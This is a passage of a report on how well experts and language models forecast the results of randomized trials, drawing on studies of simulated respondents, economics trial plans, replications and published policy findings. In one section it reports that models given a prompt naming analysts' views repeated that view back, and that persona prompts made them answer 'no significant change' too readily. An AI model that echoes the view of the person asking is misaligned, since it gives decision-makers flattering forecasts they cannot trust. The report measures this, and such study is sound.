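In a short account published by the Social Science Prediction Platform, which she has used, the psychologist Betsy Levy Paluck describes a study of public opinion around a US Supreme Court decision on abortion. Scholars and other forecasters predicted that the decision would change people's attitudes and their sense of what other people think. Her team found no evidence of either change. The study was not a randomized trial, and Paluck's account gives no figures and no reasons for the forecasts, so we can only guess what the forecasters overlooked.

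Later accounts can also exaggerate experts' errors. On the same page, Dean Yang writes that experts expected the Mozambican health programme to raise HIV testing and that it lowered testing instead. As described earlier, the fall was in the coupon measure, which the experts had not forecast. In another of Yang's studies, experts predicted that two ways of teaching people about COVID-19 would reinforce each other far less than they did.

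### Forecasts and margins of error

A trial's result can be far from the forecast without ruling the forecast out when its margin of error is wide. The table compares each result with its forecast, using 95% margins of error where the studies report enough to calculate them.

| Outcome | Average expert forecast | Result | Form of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet returns, $13 against nothing (US) | No change | +18 points | Unexpected effect |
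| Wallet returns, $94 against nothing (US) | −3 points | +27 points | Reversal |
| Time per programming task with AI | −38% to −39% | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Reversal |
| Antisocial behaviour, therapy alone | About zero | −0.20 SD (−0.41 to +0.01) | Unexpected effect |
| Antisocial behaviour, therapy and cash | About −0.08 SD | −0.245 SD (−0.45 to −0.04) | Larger than forecast |
| Reported HIV tests, Mozambique | +11.4 points | +2.3 points (−2 to +7) | Missing effect |

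The results for the wallets, the programmers and the Mozambican households clearly contradict the forecasts. In Liberia, the estimates exceed the forecasts, but both forecasts lie inside the margins of error. The 2022 working paper, *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years*, describes the effects as "far exceeding expert predictions", but the result for therapy with cash is only about 1.6 standard errors from the forecast. Researchers usually require about two before they call a difference significant, so the scholars may have been roughly right.

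### Whether surprising results hold up

A surprising result is more likely than an expected one to be a false positive, even when it is statistically significant. How much more likely depends on the prior, which is the probability, before the test, that the hypothesis is true.

Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, each with a prior of 10%, so that about 100 are true. Their trials have 80% power, meaning that they detect a true effect four times out of five, and a false-positive rate of 5%. They will get 80 significant results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones. Of these 125 significant results, 64% are true. With a prior of 50%, there would be 400 significant results from true hypotheses and 25 from false ones, and 94% would be true. In general:

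> share true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

If researchers run a second trial of the 125 hypotheses that had a 10% prior and passed the first trial, about 64 of the true ones and two of the false ones will pass again. The share that is true then rises to 97% among hypotheses that pass both trials. Low power reduces the share, and at 30% power only 40% of the significant results from the first round would be true.

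Surprising null results have a similar problem. If 900 of 1,000 programmes work, trials with 80% power will miss 180 of those that work and correctly find no effect for 95 of the 100 that don't. About 65% of the null results would then come from programmes that work. The lack of a significant result in Mozambique is therefore fairly weak evidence that the programme didn't work, and the result's margin of error is more informative.

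The wallet result looks secure. If we use the 29% of economists who expected returns to rise as a rough prior, the formula gives a probability of 87% after one significant result, and the same pattern then appeared in almost every country. The result for the programmers is less certain. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the internet forum LessWrong, allows for the chance that a similar trial with other developers and projects would have come out differently. It estimates a 66% to 79% probability that early-2025 tools slowed such developers down on average, depending on the assumptions. The calculation assumes no prior view on whether AI helps or hinders, so starting from the experts' expectations would give a lower figure. Even if the tools did not slow such developers down on average, the experts' forecast for this particular trial was still badly wrong.

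Several projects have repeated published experiments to find out how often the results hold up, and have also had researchers bet on the outcomes. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered classic experiments in social psychology and decision research, with a median of more than 1,000 citations. Students at the University of Hong Kong repeated them with online participants. A replication counted as successful if it found a significant effect in the original direction. Forecasters first estimated the probability that each replication would succeed in a survey, and then received $50 each to trade on the outcomes.

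| | Prediction markets | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of replicating | 70% | 65% |
| Share that replicated | 57% | 57% |
| Correlation with outcomes | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Outcomes called correctly | 18 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

Predicting that all 28 experiments would replicate would have been right 16 times, only two fewer than the market. With so few experiments, the correlations are also very imprecise, and the survey's could easily be zero. Both correlations are lower than those Evans and colleagues found across studies. Like the psychologists in Bowen's data, these forecasters expected too many findings to replicate. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts cannot replace replications.

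The strength of the original evidence is an easier guide to whether a finding will replicate. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite pooled data from earlier projects, in which 74% of findings replicated if their p-value was below 0.005, but only 28% if it was between 0.005 and the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.) The main wallet result, at less than 0.0001, is well within the stronger group. The slowdown among programmers, at roughly 0.03, and the effect of therapy with cash, at 0.019, are in the weaker group, and the effect of therapy alone, at 0.059, just misses the usual threshold. The 28% comes mostly from laboratory-style experiments in fields where journals preferred positive results, so it is probably too low for a field trial like the Liberian one, which had a single main outcome specified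 in advance.

Twelve of the 28 classic findings did not replicate. The new samples were large enough to detect an effect of the original size at least 95% of the time, so most of those twelve effects were probably absent or much smaller than reported. An expert who had forecast little or no effect before one of the original experiments would have been marked wrong because of the experiment's error.

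## The view that AI forecasts already match or beat the experts

A pool of experts takes time to assemble and still makes the mistakes its members share. A language model answers within minutes, so it can be useful even if it is only nearly as accurate as the pool. Some researchers think models are already that accurate, and they have good evidence from survey experiments and, since November 2026, from field trials in economics. Fewer studies compare models with experts directly, and most of those used models that are now out of date.

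### Simulated respondents

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. One group might read an argument for a carbon tax and another a neutral passage. The difference between the groups' average support for the tax is the treatment effect. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to forecast such effects. *Nature* published the final version in 2026, with Ashokkumar as first author. That version covers 469 effects from 70 pre-registered experiments, with 119,330 participants in nationally representative American samples.

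The researchers did not ask GPT-4 how large an effect would be. They used it to simulate the participants and calculated the effect from the simulated answers:

1. They gave the model a short profile of an American, the text that one group in the experiment had read, and the outcome question with its answer options.
2. GPT-4 estimated how that person would answer.
3. They repeated this for a representative sample of people and for every group in the experiment.
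4. They averaged the simulated answers within each group.
5. They subtracted the control group's average from the treatment group's, and the difference was the forecast.

Suppose the simulated respondents rate the carbon tax at 52 out of 100 after the neutral passage and 60 after the argument, for a forecast effect of +8 points. If real participants rate it at 47 and 51, the true effect is +4, so the forecast has the right sign but is twice the true size. The simulated respondents also rate the tax 5 points too high after the neutral passage, but an error that is the same in both groups cancels in the subtraction, so a model can misjudge Americans' opinions and still predict what changes them.

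In the working paper, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. The final version describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for experiments not published or posted online before GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model was not simply recalling results. It also stayed high with well-known open-weight models.

The human forecasters for the 70 survey experiments were lay people. The comparison with experts used 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower there, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This may be the study's best result, because it was measured against pools rather than single experts. The correlations probably fell because megastudies are harder to forecast. Across 70 experiments on different subjects, a forecaster can get a good correlation partly by knowing that people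 change their minds more easily on some subjects than on others. The treatments in a megastudy all target the same outcome, so the forecaster has to tell similar treatments apart.

GPT-4's forecasts were systematically too large, as human forecasts usually are. In the 2024 working paper, GPT-4's scaled-down forecasts had an error of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for people. Combining the two sets of forecasts reduced the error to 4.7 points.

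These three figures allow a rough estimate of how correlated GPT-4's errors were with the people's, assuming that the figures are root mean squared errors and that the combined forecast is a plain average. The combined forecast would have missed by about 5.7 points if the errors were perfectly correlated, and by about 4.0 if they were uncorrelated. It actually missed by 4.7, which implies a correlation of about 0.4. The true correlation is probably lower, because chance error in a survey result adds the same error to both forecasts.

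A second pool of people would add much less. Based on the estimates for the key-pressing experiment, the errors of two separate pools of 208 academics would have a correlation of about 0.99, because pooling removes almost all error except what academics share. If GPT-4's errors are that different from people's, a model is worth consulting even when it is no more accurate than the pool. The two estimates come from different experiments and different kinds of forecasters, so the contrast may be smaller in practice.

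GPT-4 seems to do less well with interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer*, an article on interviewing people with language models, reports that Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Experts also find interactions hard, as in the COVID-19 study described earlier.

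Most of this evidence concerns what people say after reading a text, but most policies aim to change behaviour. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), by researchers at Oxford and Florence, examines simulated participants in two vaccination trials, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden, where administrative records showed who got vaccinated. The researchers warn that a model may imitate people's observed behaviour well and still fail to predict how they will respond to an intervention.

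### Forecasts from study plans

Instead of simulating participants, researchers can describe the trial to a model and ask it to predict the effect. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. Vivalt also asked for the size of the effect, and used trials whose results came out in 2026.

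She began with public plans from two registries, one run by the American Economic Association and the other part of the Open Science Framework. Most of the work after that was finding questions that a published number could answer.

| Stage | Papers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Results first public in 2026, plan detailed enough | 39 | 14,103 |
| Question matched to a reported result | 39 | 5,307 |
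| Result convertible to SD | 39 | 3,171 |
| Result is a treatment effect | 39 | 3,068 |
| Passed the remaining checks | 36 | 1,459 |

Claude Opus 5 drafted the questions from the plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them for duplicates, gaps and unclear units. Neither model had the papers with the results. Vivalt separately extracted the numbers from those papers and paired each question with the closest result. Each pair then received a score from 0 to 100 for how well the planned question matched the reported result. Pairs were excluded if they scored below 60 or if there was evidence that the result answered a materially different question, such as one about another treatment arm or time period. These checks were done without access to the forecasts, so the model's accuracy on a pair could not affect whether it was kept.

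Only about one question in ten remained. Researchers plan more analyses than they report, and they often change an outcome or a sample. The remaining questions cover subjects from AI tutoring to HIV medication and ask about main results, effects on subgroups and effects at later dates. Nearly all the studies were randomized. The two exceptions among the original 39 papers examined school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food assistance.

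For each study, the forecasting models received the plan and the questions, with no web search or other tools. They gave an average forecast and a range, and were told to allow for chance variation in the trial. Vivalt scored each model only on papers that appeared after its training cutoff, which for GPT-6 Astra left 862 questions from 21 papers. The table shows every model's score on those 21 papers. The last column shows the error after subtracting the part due to chance in the trials, for the 19 papers that provided enough information.

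| Forecaster | MSE | MSE without trial noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

Astra's squared error is 47% lower than that of always predicting zero, and 62% lower with the noise removed. It is also well below the error from using the mean of the other papers, even though that benchmark uses results no forecaster would have had in advance. Astra's median miss was 0.053 SD, compared with that benchmark's 0.082. On a yes-or-no outcome like reported HIV testing in Mozambique, a miss of 0.053 SD would be about 2.5 percentage points, whereas the experts in that trial missed by 9 points.

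Astra also got the scale of the effects roughly right. The line of best fit between its forecasts and the results has a slope of 0.86, where correctly scaled forecasts would have a slope of 1. Its forecasts therefore need much less rescaling than those from GPT-4's simulated respondents.

These scores weight each paper equally, even though three of the 21 papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions. The plans for those three also described results from pilot studies, which might have made forecasting easier. Without those papers, Astra's MSE is 0.023 and the MSE from predicting zero rises to 0.044, so they do not explain Astra's advantage.

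Vivalt also compared the models with a method analysts can use without them: averaging earlier trials of the same kind of programme. She used an older collection of development studies with 47 combinations of programme and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment. For each combination, she repeatedly left out one study and predicted it from the others. The MSE was 0.095, more than four times Astra's 0.021. But the older studies had larger effects, which leave room for larger errors. After she scaled those effects down to match the ones in the 21 new papers, the MSE fell to 0.035, and the remaining gap with Astra could be due to chance (p = 0.12). For the 32 papers published since February, a similar comparison is statistically significant for every model she tested except GPT-5.1. A model that has read the plan therefore seems to predict at least as well as an average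 of similar trials, and it can also be used where no similar trials exist.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also informative. Only GPT-5.1 had poor interval coverage, with 65% of the results falling inside its 80% intervals. When a model gave a wider interval, its forecast also tended to be further from the result, so an official could treat a wide interval as a warning that the forecast may be far off.

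The largest errors were concentrated in a few papers. Leaving out one paper at a time gives Astra an MSE between 0.018 and 0.022. The low end implies that a single paper contributed about a fifth of the total squared error, with a typical miss of around 0.3 SD, which is larger than the Mozambique experts' miss. Across all 36 papers, a model's MSE on a single paper exceeded 0.10 in 16 cases, which also corresponds to misses of more than 0.3 SD.

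Vivalt's study had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether economists would have predicted those results, or any others, better than the models did. It also has no separate score for surprising results, and relatively few of the effects in its sample were in the undesirable direction. The study does show that models forecast ordinary economic trials with small errors, and more accurately than simple rules do.

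The sample may also favour the models, because Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. Within each type of registration, models tended to make smaller errors on studies with longer plans. She sees this as partly good news, because researchers could get better forecasts by writing fuller descriptions. But an official with a two-page proposal should probably expect larger errors than those in this sample.

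Vivalt asks whether, if models can already forecast results this well, her fellow economists gain much from studies that barely change anyone's expectations. She suggests that they take on more ambitious projects.

### Models and experts on the same questions

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's forecasts of 24 effects with forecasts that 119 researchers had made. The effects came from an experiment on anger at work with 7,665 participants from 23 countries. Each participant saw or read about a man or a woman reacting to an incident at work, either angrily or not, and rated that person on six characteristics, including competence, warmth and dominance. The experimenters calculated the difference anger made to each of the six ratings, separately for each of the four combinations of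 the rater's gender and the rated person's gender, which gave 24 effects.

Lippert and colleagues sent the same prompt 50 times to GPT-4 and 50 times to the older GPT-3.5, then averaged each model's answers. For a second study, they asked two groups from a university subject pool, mostly students, to make the same forecasts, at first without help.

| Pooled forecast | Correlation with results | MSE |
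|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| University group 1, unaided | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| University group 2, unaided | 0.84 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 came close to matching a pool of 119 specialists on squared error, which is impressive for a model from 2023. The typical miss was about 0.14 SD for the specialists, 0.17 SD for GPT-4 and around 0.4 SD for the university groups. People often cite the two correlations at the top of the table as evidence that GPT-4 matched the experts, but one of the university groups had a higher correlation than either. A high correlation was therefore apparently not hard to achieve on this task, and squared error separates the forecasters much better.

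GPT-4's individual answers were more accurate on average than individual researchers' forecasts. The median squared error was 0.09 for both, but the mean was 0.11 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for the researchers, because some researchers were very far off. The worst of GPT-4's 50 answers had an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 3.33 for the worst researcher. GPT-4 would therefore have been the safer choice for an official who could ask only one adviser.

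In the anger experiment, the researchers expected to repeat an earlier finding that anger raises a man's status at work and lowers a woman's. They overestimated this gender bias, which surprisingly did not reliably appear across the 27 versions of the experiment. It is hard to tell from GPT-4's high correlations whether it made the same mistake because, as Lippert and colleagues point out, the correlations mostly reflect differences between the six characteristics. A forecaster who knew that anger makes people seem less warm and more dominant would have scored well even if they were completely wrong about gender.

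Another weakness is that the researchers who wrote the prompt already knew the results. They tried to limit their influence by committing to a single prompt, but they did not pre-register this part of the work. They recommend that future tests collect forecasts before the experiment.

BrainBench, a test from University College London, became well known in 2024 because language models easily beat neuroscientists on it. Participants saw two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one genuine and one with altered results, and had to pick the genuine one. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, language models were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists with an average of ten years' experience. Guessing would score 50%. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that a model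 with extra training on neuroscience reached 86%.

Picking one of two finished abstracts, as in BrainBench, is easier than forecasting because the true result is already on the page. Someone who would never have predicted it may still recognise it as the more plausible of the two. The test also doesn't require estimating the size of an effect. BrainBench is good evidence that models learn the patterns in a scientific literature better than most individual specialists, but an adviser on a new programme has to predict the result without being given two options.

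*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists wrote 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements and asks for the outcome. About 40% are multiple-choice, 32% ask for an answer in words and 28% ask for a number, which must fall within a range the specialists considered close enough. A separate group of specialists, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields.

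Individual specialists were right about 20% of the time, and the 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. An earlier version by Sehwag and colleagues gives 25.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 23.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 20.6% for GPT-5.2. So the best models of late 2025 did slightly better than individual specialists, though both did badly. Guessing may account for a fair part of these scores. If each multiple-choice question has three or four options and one correct answer, random guessing on those questions alone would give 10% to 13% overall.

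The specialists were much better than the models at judging which of their answers to trust. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The specialists got about 5% of the questions right at the lowest rating and about 80% at the highest, while the models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could act on a specialist's forecast when the specialist gave the question the highest rating, but this would be useful only occasionally. The specialists' overall accuracy was 20%, so at most about a fifth of their answers can have had that rating.

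The models were also more accurate on the questions that the specialists had rated as feasible to predict. Human experts can therefore help people decide when to trust an AI forecast by judging whether the question is predictable, even if their own forecasts are no better.

These ratings seem to conflict with Vivalt's finding that wider intervals go with larger errors. The two studies covered different subjects and used different questions about uncertainty, so both findings may be correct. Improved calibration could also explain the difference. GPT-5.1 is the only model in Vivalt's study from the same period as the SciPredict models, and the only one whose intervals were clearly too narrow.

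SciPredict also tested whether background information helps. Relevant facts chosen by specialists raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Most models became less accurate when they first wrote their own background notes. Part of the gain from the specialists' facts came from facts the models could already state correctly when asked, which suggests that models sometimes have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it.

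### What current models have yet to show

GPT-4, which came close to the experts in the anger experiment and the megastudies, dates from 2023. No published test seems to compare current models with experts on the same trials, probably partly because of the cost. SciPredict cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of specialists' time to put together, and by the end of 2026 newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

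For now, the best substitute is to compare models and experts indirectly, by dividing each forecaster's MSE by the MSE of predicting zero on the same trials. The units cancel out, and a ratio below 1 means the forecaster did better than predicting zero.

| Forecaster | Trials | MSE ÷ MSE of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 economics papers | 0.53 |
| Individual experts | Nudge-unit trials | 7.3 |
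| Individual experts | Flu messages | 13 |
| Individual experts | Gym nudges | About 200 |

The gap is very large, but the comparison favours Astra in two ways. The nudges had small effects, so a forecast of zero would be unusually accurate, and the experts saw only descriptions of the treatments, while Astra had full study plans. Even so, a gap this large makes it likely that a current model would beat the average individual expert on the nudge trials, since it would only have to avoid large overestimates. It is much less clear that it would beat a good pool of expert forecasts. The academics' pooled forecast did well in the key-pressing experiment, and nobody has published a comparable result for a current model on that task.

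AI has also done well against human forecasters in newer contests on other kinds of questions. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models and people predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while fundraising was still under way. The models compared the projects in pairs, and the researchers turned the 870 comparisons into a ranking. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, while the human forecasters' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, puts the best AI systems level with top human forecasters on world events. However, the institute last collected human predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

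Skill at predicting events may not carry over fully to predicting trial results. Systems that compete to forecast world events can look up news, prices and past data about each event. A treatment effect depends on what would have happened without the programme, which a system usually can't look up before the trial's results are published.

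## The view that language models repeat common expectations and miss surprises

A language model could forecast ordinary trial results well and still miss the few that change people's minds. Critics of AI forecasting expect this because of how language models learn. Their explanation is plausible, and they can cite some striking failures, but there is little evidence that models do worse on surprising results than on ordinary ones.

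### Why errors should follow expectations

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. That text contains people's beliefs about what works, and the studies in it mostly come from journals that prefer positive results. A model asked to predict how people will behave draws on learned patterns of language and performs no statistical inference, according to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025). Its forecast should therefore be close to what a well-read person would expect.

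If this view is right, models should score worse on surprising findings than on expected ones, and their wrong answers should match the common view. They should also predict too few null results, because journals publish too few. A model should make the same mistake when asked again, and other companies' models should make it too, since they all learn from much the same text.

Missing surprises is not enough to prove the critics right. Suppose that 90 of 100 programmes work as intended. A forecaster who always predicts success is right 90% of the time and misses all ten surprises, and nobody can do better without information that separates the ten from the ninety. The criticism is more serious if models miss surprises that they had the information to predict. This is plausible, because their training text also contains past surprises. For example, economists have been writing about daycare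 fines for 25 years, so the training text has ample evidence that a fine can backfire.

### Forty published findings

Yanjie He tested this in May 2026 with 40 published policy findings from 11 countries, sorted into 13 obvious, six ambiguous and 21 counterintuitive. One obvious finding was that expanding Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, increases the use of healthcare. A counterintuitive one was that violent crime fell when violent films came out, apparently because people who might have committed crimes were at the cinema. For 26 findings, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. For each of the other 14, they answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a rise in the minimum wage had reduced employment.

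Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) answered each question ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. One prompt contained only the question. Another told the model that it was an experienced econometrician. A third asked it to think step by step, and a fourth gave it a template with headings for causes, confounding factors and a prediction. The last prompt mentioned invented analysts who believed that the policy had made no difference.

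The table shows accuracy on the 26 questions about direction. The figures for the 18 obvious and ambiguous cases follow from the published averages.

| Prompt | 8 counterintuitive cases | 18 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 85% | 98% |
| Step by step | 84% | 97% |
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| Econometrician | 65% | 48% |
| Invented analysts | 42% | 31% |

Compared with the plain question, thinking step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the obvious cases but by only 13.8 points on the counterintuitive ones. In a statistical model of all the answers, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 on obvious cases and about 5 on counterintuitive ones. He suggests the reasoning starts from the same intuition that produces the wrong answer and only partly departs from it, and calls the result "slow talking".

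The two hardest cases were both counterintuitive. Models were right about the daycare fines 39% of the time and about concealed-handgun laws 38% of the time, when guessing would score 33%. The mistakes were stable, since taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the counterintuitive questions about direction only from 69% to 71.9%. Where the correct answer was an increase, 72% of the wrong answers were a decrease, so models usually predicted the opposite effect rather than no effect. Accuracy did not depend on how often a finding had been cited, which He takes as a sign that the models know the literature but do not reason well with it.

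The invented analysts reduced accuracy more than anything else. Accuracy on all 26 questions about direction fell from 72% with the plain question to 34%, about the same as guessing. An official who mentions the department's view when asking for a forecast may get that view repeated back.

### What the forty cases cannot show

In the most direct test of the critics' view, models did about equally well on counterintuitive and obvious questions about direction. Averaged over all the prompts, they got 69% of the counterintuitive questions right and 68.2% of the obvious ones.

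The tie depends on the two worst prompts, which makes it less reassuring. Telling the model that it was an econometrician made it overcautious, and 65% of its errors with that prompt were answers of "no significant change". The prompt with invented analysts also made it overcautious. Both prompts lowered accuracy more on ordinary cases than on surprising ones, which cancelled out the gap of about 13 points seen with the two best prompts. A serious user would choose one of the better prompts, so the gap is probably the fairer result.

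But the 13-point shortfall rests on eight cases, and it would appear if every model always got a single case wrong and did as well as usual on the other seven. Over all prompts, the two hardest cases, daycare fines and handgun laws, also lower the average for counterintuitive cases considerably. The other six average about 79%, well above the obvious cases. The handgun case is also a doubtful test because specialists still dispute the laws' effect, so a model's "wrong" answer may match the view of some specialists.

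The other 13 counterintuitive cases were yes-or-no questions, and they provide almost no evidence of whether models can anticipate surprising findings. Models answered 98.7% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but the correct answer to all 14 was "no", so always answering "no" would have scored 100%.

A different problem with the questions about direction is that they are worded as "If this policy had NOT been implemented, what would have happened to" the outcome. For the daycare fines, the correct answer is a decrease, because there would have been less lateness without the fine. A sensible reader might think lateness would have stayed as it was and choose "no significant change". A model that has learned that the fine increased lateness could forget to reverse the direction and answer "increase", the same answer a model would give if it expected fines to work. The scores therefore don't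 show whether a wrong answer comes from a conventional belief or a misread question. The wording may also explain why models got only 73% of the ordinary cases right with the plain question, and why a little reasoning helped so much.

He also calls intuitiveness the dominant factor, but the figure he cites measures differences between cases that his three categories of intuitiveness do not explain. Those differences account for about two thirds of the variation in the statistical model (an intraclass correlation of 0.67), which already includes the categories separately. Some findings are much harder for language models than others, but being counterintuitive does not seem to be the main reason.

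The newest OpenAI model in the test showed no weakness on surprises at all.

| Model | 8 counterintuitive cases | All 26 questions about direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2% | 51.7% |

Only GPT-4.1, the weakest of the four models, did worse on the counterintuitive cases than on the whole set. No panel of experts took the test, but the three annotators who checked the sorting also tried to predict all 40 findings. The one with a background in economics got 26 right, and the statistician and the medic got 25 each. They averaged about 63%, compared with 79.6% for the models. If the models only repeated what educated people expect, they should have scored about the same as the annotators, though the answers may have been in their training data.

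### Larger collections of findings

Two much larger collections give better evidence that models' errors have a pattern. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) collected 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. They had a model write two alternatives to each conclusion, one reversing it and one saying the treatment had no effect. GPT models then read a description of the experiment and chose between the original conclusion and the two alternatives, 20 times each. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time.

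Models got 71% of the conclusions right nearly every time and 18% wrong nearly every time. Those 18% account for roughly four fifths of all the mistakes, so asking GPT-4o again would seldom help, and getting the same answer twice does not show that it is correct. Numerical forecasts were also stable. When Vivalt repeated her requests word for word, the new forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97 with the old ones.

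Chen and colleagues report that the failures cluster in experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their data give this little support. In the most accurate version of their method, the subject of a conclusion and its positive or negative tone together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, which could easily be due to chance. There was a pattern in some other versions. For example, models were better at predicting conclusions about ethnicity when the tone was positive. Nobody recorded what people had expected these experiments to find, so we can't tell whether the 18% were surprising results.

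Null results are a cleaner test, because models that repeat common expectations should overlook them. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in top economics and finance journals and asked 19 models to classify samples of them. On average, the models correctly classified 78% of the positive effects, 64% of the negative ones, 35% of the mixed results and 19% of the null results. When the researchers removed the description of the setting and offered "unknown" as an answer, GPT-4o chose it less than 10% of the time.

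This fits the critics' account well, though sensible forecasting can also produce a low score on null results. Null results are rare in top journals, so a forecaster who wants to be right as often as possible will rarely predict them. This habit does harm when the model forecasts the results of an ordinary government programme, where null results may be much more common. The form of the question probably matters too. A model that must name a direction can hardly express that an effect is close to zero, whereas the models in Vivalt's study gave numbers and could forecast 0.02 SD.

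The same collection also shows which expectations the models have absorbed. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) used four language models to label what a pro-market economist and a pro-intervention economist would each expect of every finding. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. For instance, a pro-market economist would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while a pro-intervention economist would expect employment to hold up. The 20 models tested were 12 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these contested findings than on the rest. They were right 70% of the time when the evidence matched the pro-intervention expectation and 60% when it matched the pro-market one. This gap was 20 points in healthcare and 1 point in trade, and two recent Claude models leaned slightly the other way.

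The models do lean towards the interventionist side, but less than the 10-point gap suggests. When the evidence favoured one side, it was the interventionist side 58% of the time, and the models predicted that side about 60% of the time. Any forecaster who leans towards the more common answer will score better where that answer is correct. So the models were about right on how often the evidence favours the interventionist side, but they predicted that side too readily in the exceptions.

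### Models and a panel of leading economists

If models repeat the conventional view, they should resemble the average economist more than any particular one. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared 15 models with 179 prominent economists on a panel run by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, who regularly say how far they agree with statements about trade, taxes, finance and other policy questions. The comparison covers 885 statements and 45,983 answers from 2011 to 2026.

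The models chose the panel's most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time. Individual panel members chose it 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models chose it more often than that. The models were also less likely to agree with very confident economists, who tended to hold minority opinions. Such a model is good at reporting what the profession thinks. But when the profession is wrong, as it was about the lost wallets, the few economists who disagree are more useful, and the model is less likely to give the same answers as they do.

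Gürdal and Torul also found that models' answers were further from the majority view when the economists disagreed. They conclude that models fail on contested questions. Agreement with the majority is a poor test of accuracy, though, because the majority may be wrong, and when opinion is divided the most common answer may belong to only 40% of the panel.

 

Models also agree with one another more than economists do. Two models gave the same answer to a statement 69% of the time on average, compared with 39% for two economists. Part of this gap arises because models almost never chose "strongly agree" and so had fewer answers to differ over. But their answers were also more closely correlated (0.65, compared with 0.37 for the economists), and models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same one. Combining forecasts does not remove errors that the forecasters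 share, so combining several models' answers may help less than combining those of the same number of economists.

### Two vaccination trials

The studies above use published findings or opinions, while *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* examines two field trials. The models perform poorly, for reasons that the critics' mechanism does not entirely explain. In Sweden, 8,286 adults received one of five treatments or none. The treatments included a payment of about $24 for getting a COVID-19 vaccination and a task in which people thought of arguments for vaccination. In rural Ghana, villagers watched a short video containing a health message, an offer of about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated, or unrelated material.

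The researchers gave five models a description of each participant and the treatment, and asked for the probability that the person would get vaccinated. They compared the treatment effects implied by these probabilities with the effects observed among the 60% of participants they had set aside. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points.

| Treatment | Trial | GPT-4o | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
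|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, Sweden | +4.7 | +4.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Arguments, Sweden | +0.5 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +36.3 | +43.1 | +23.6 |
| $3, Ghana | +13.3 | −5.5 | +4.2 | −39.2 | −34.9 | +11.2 |
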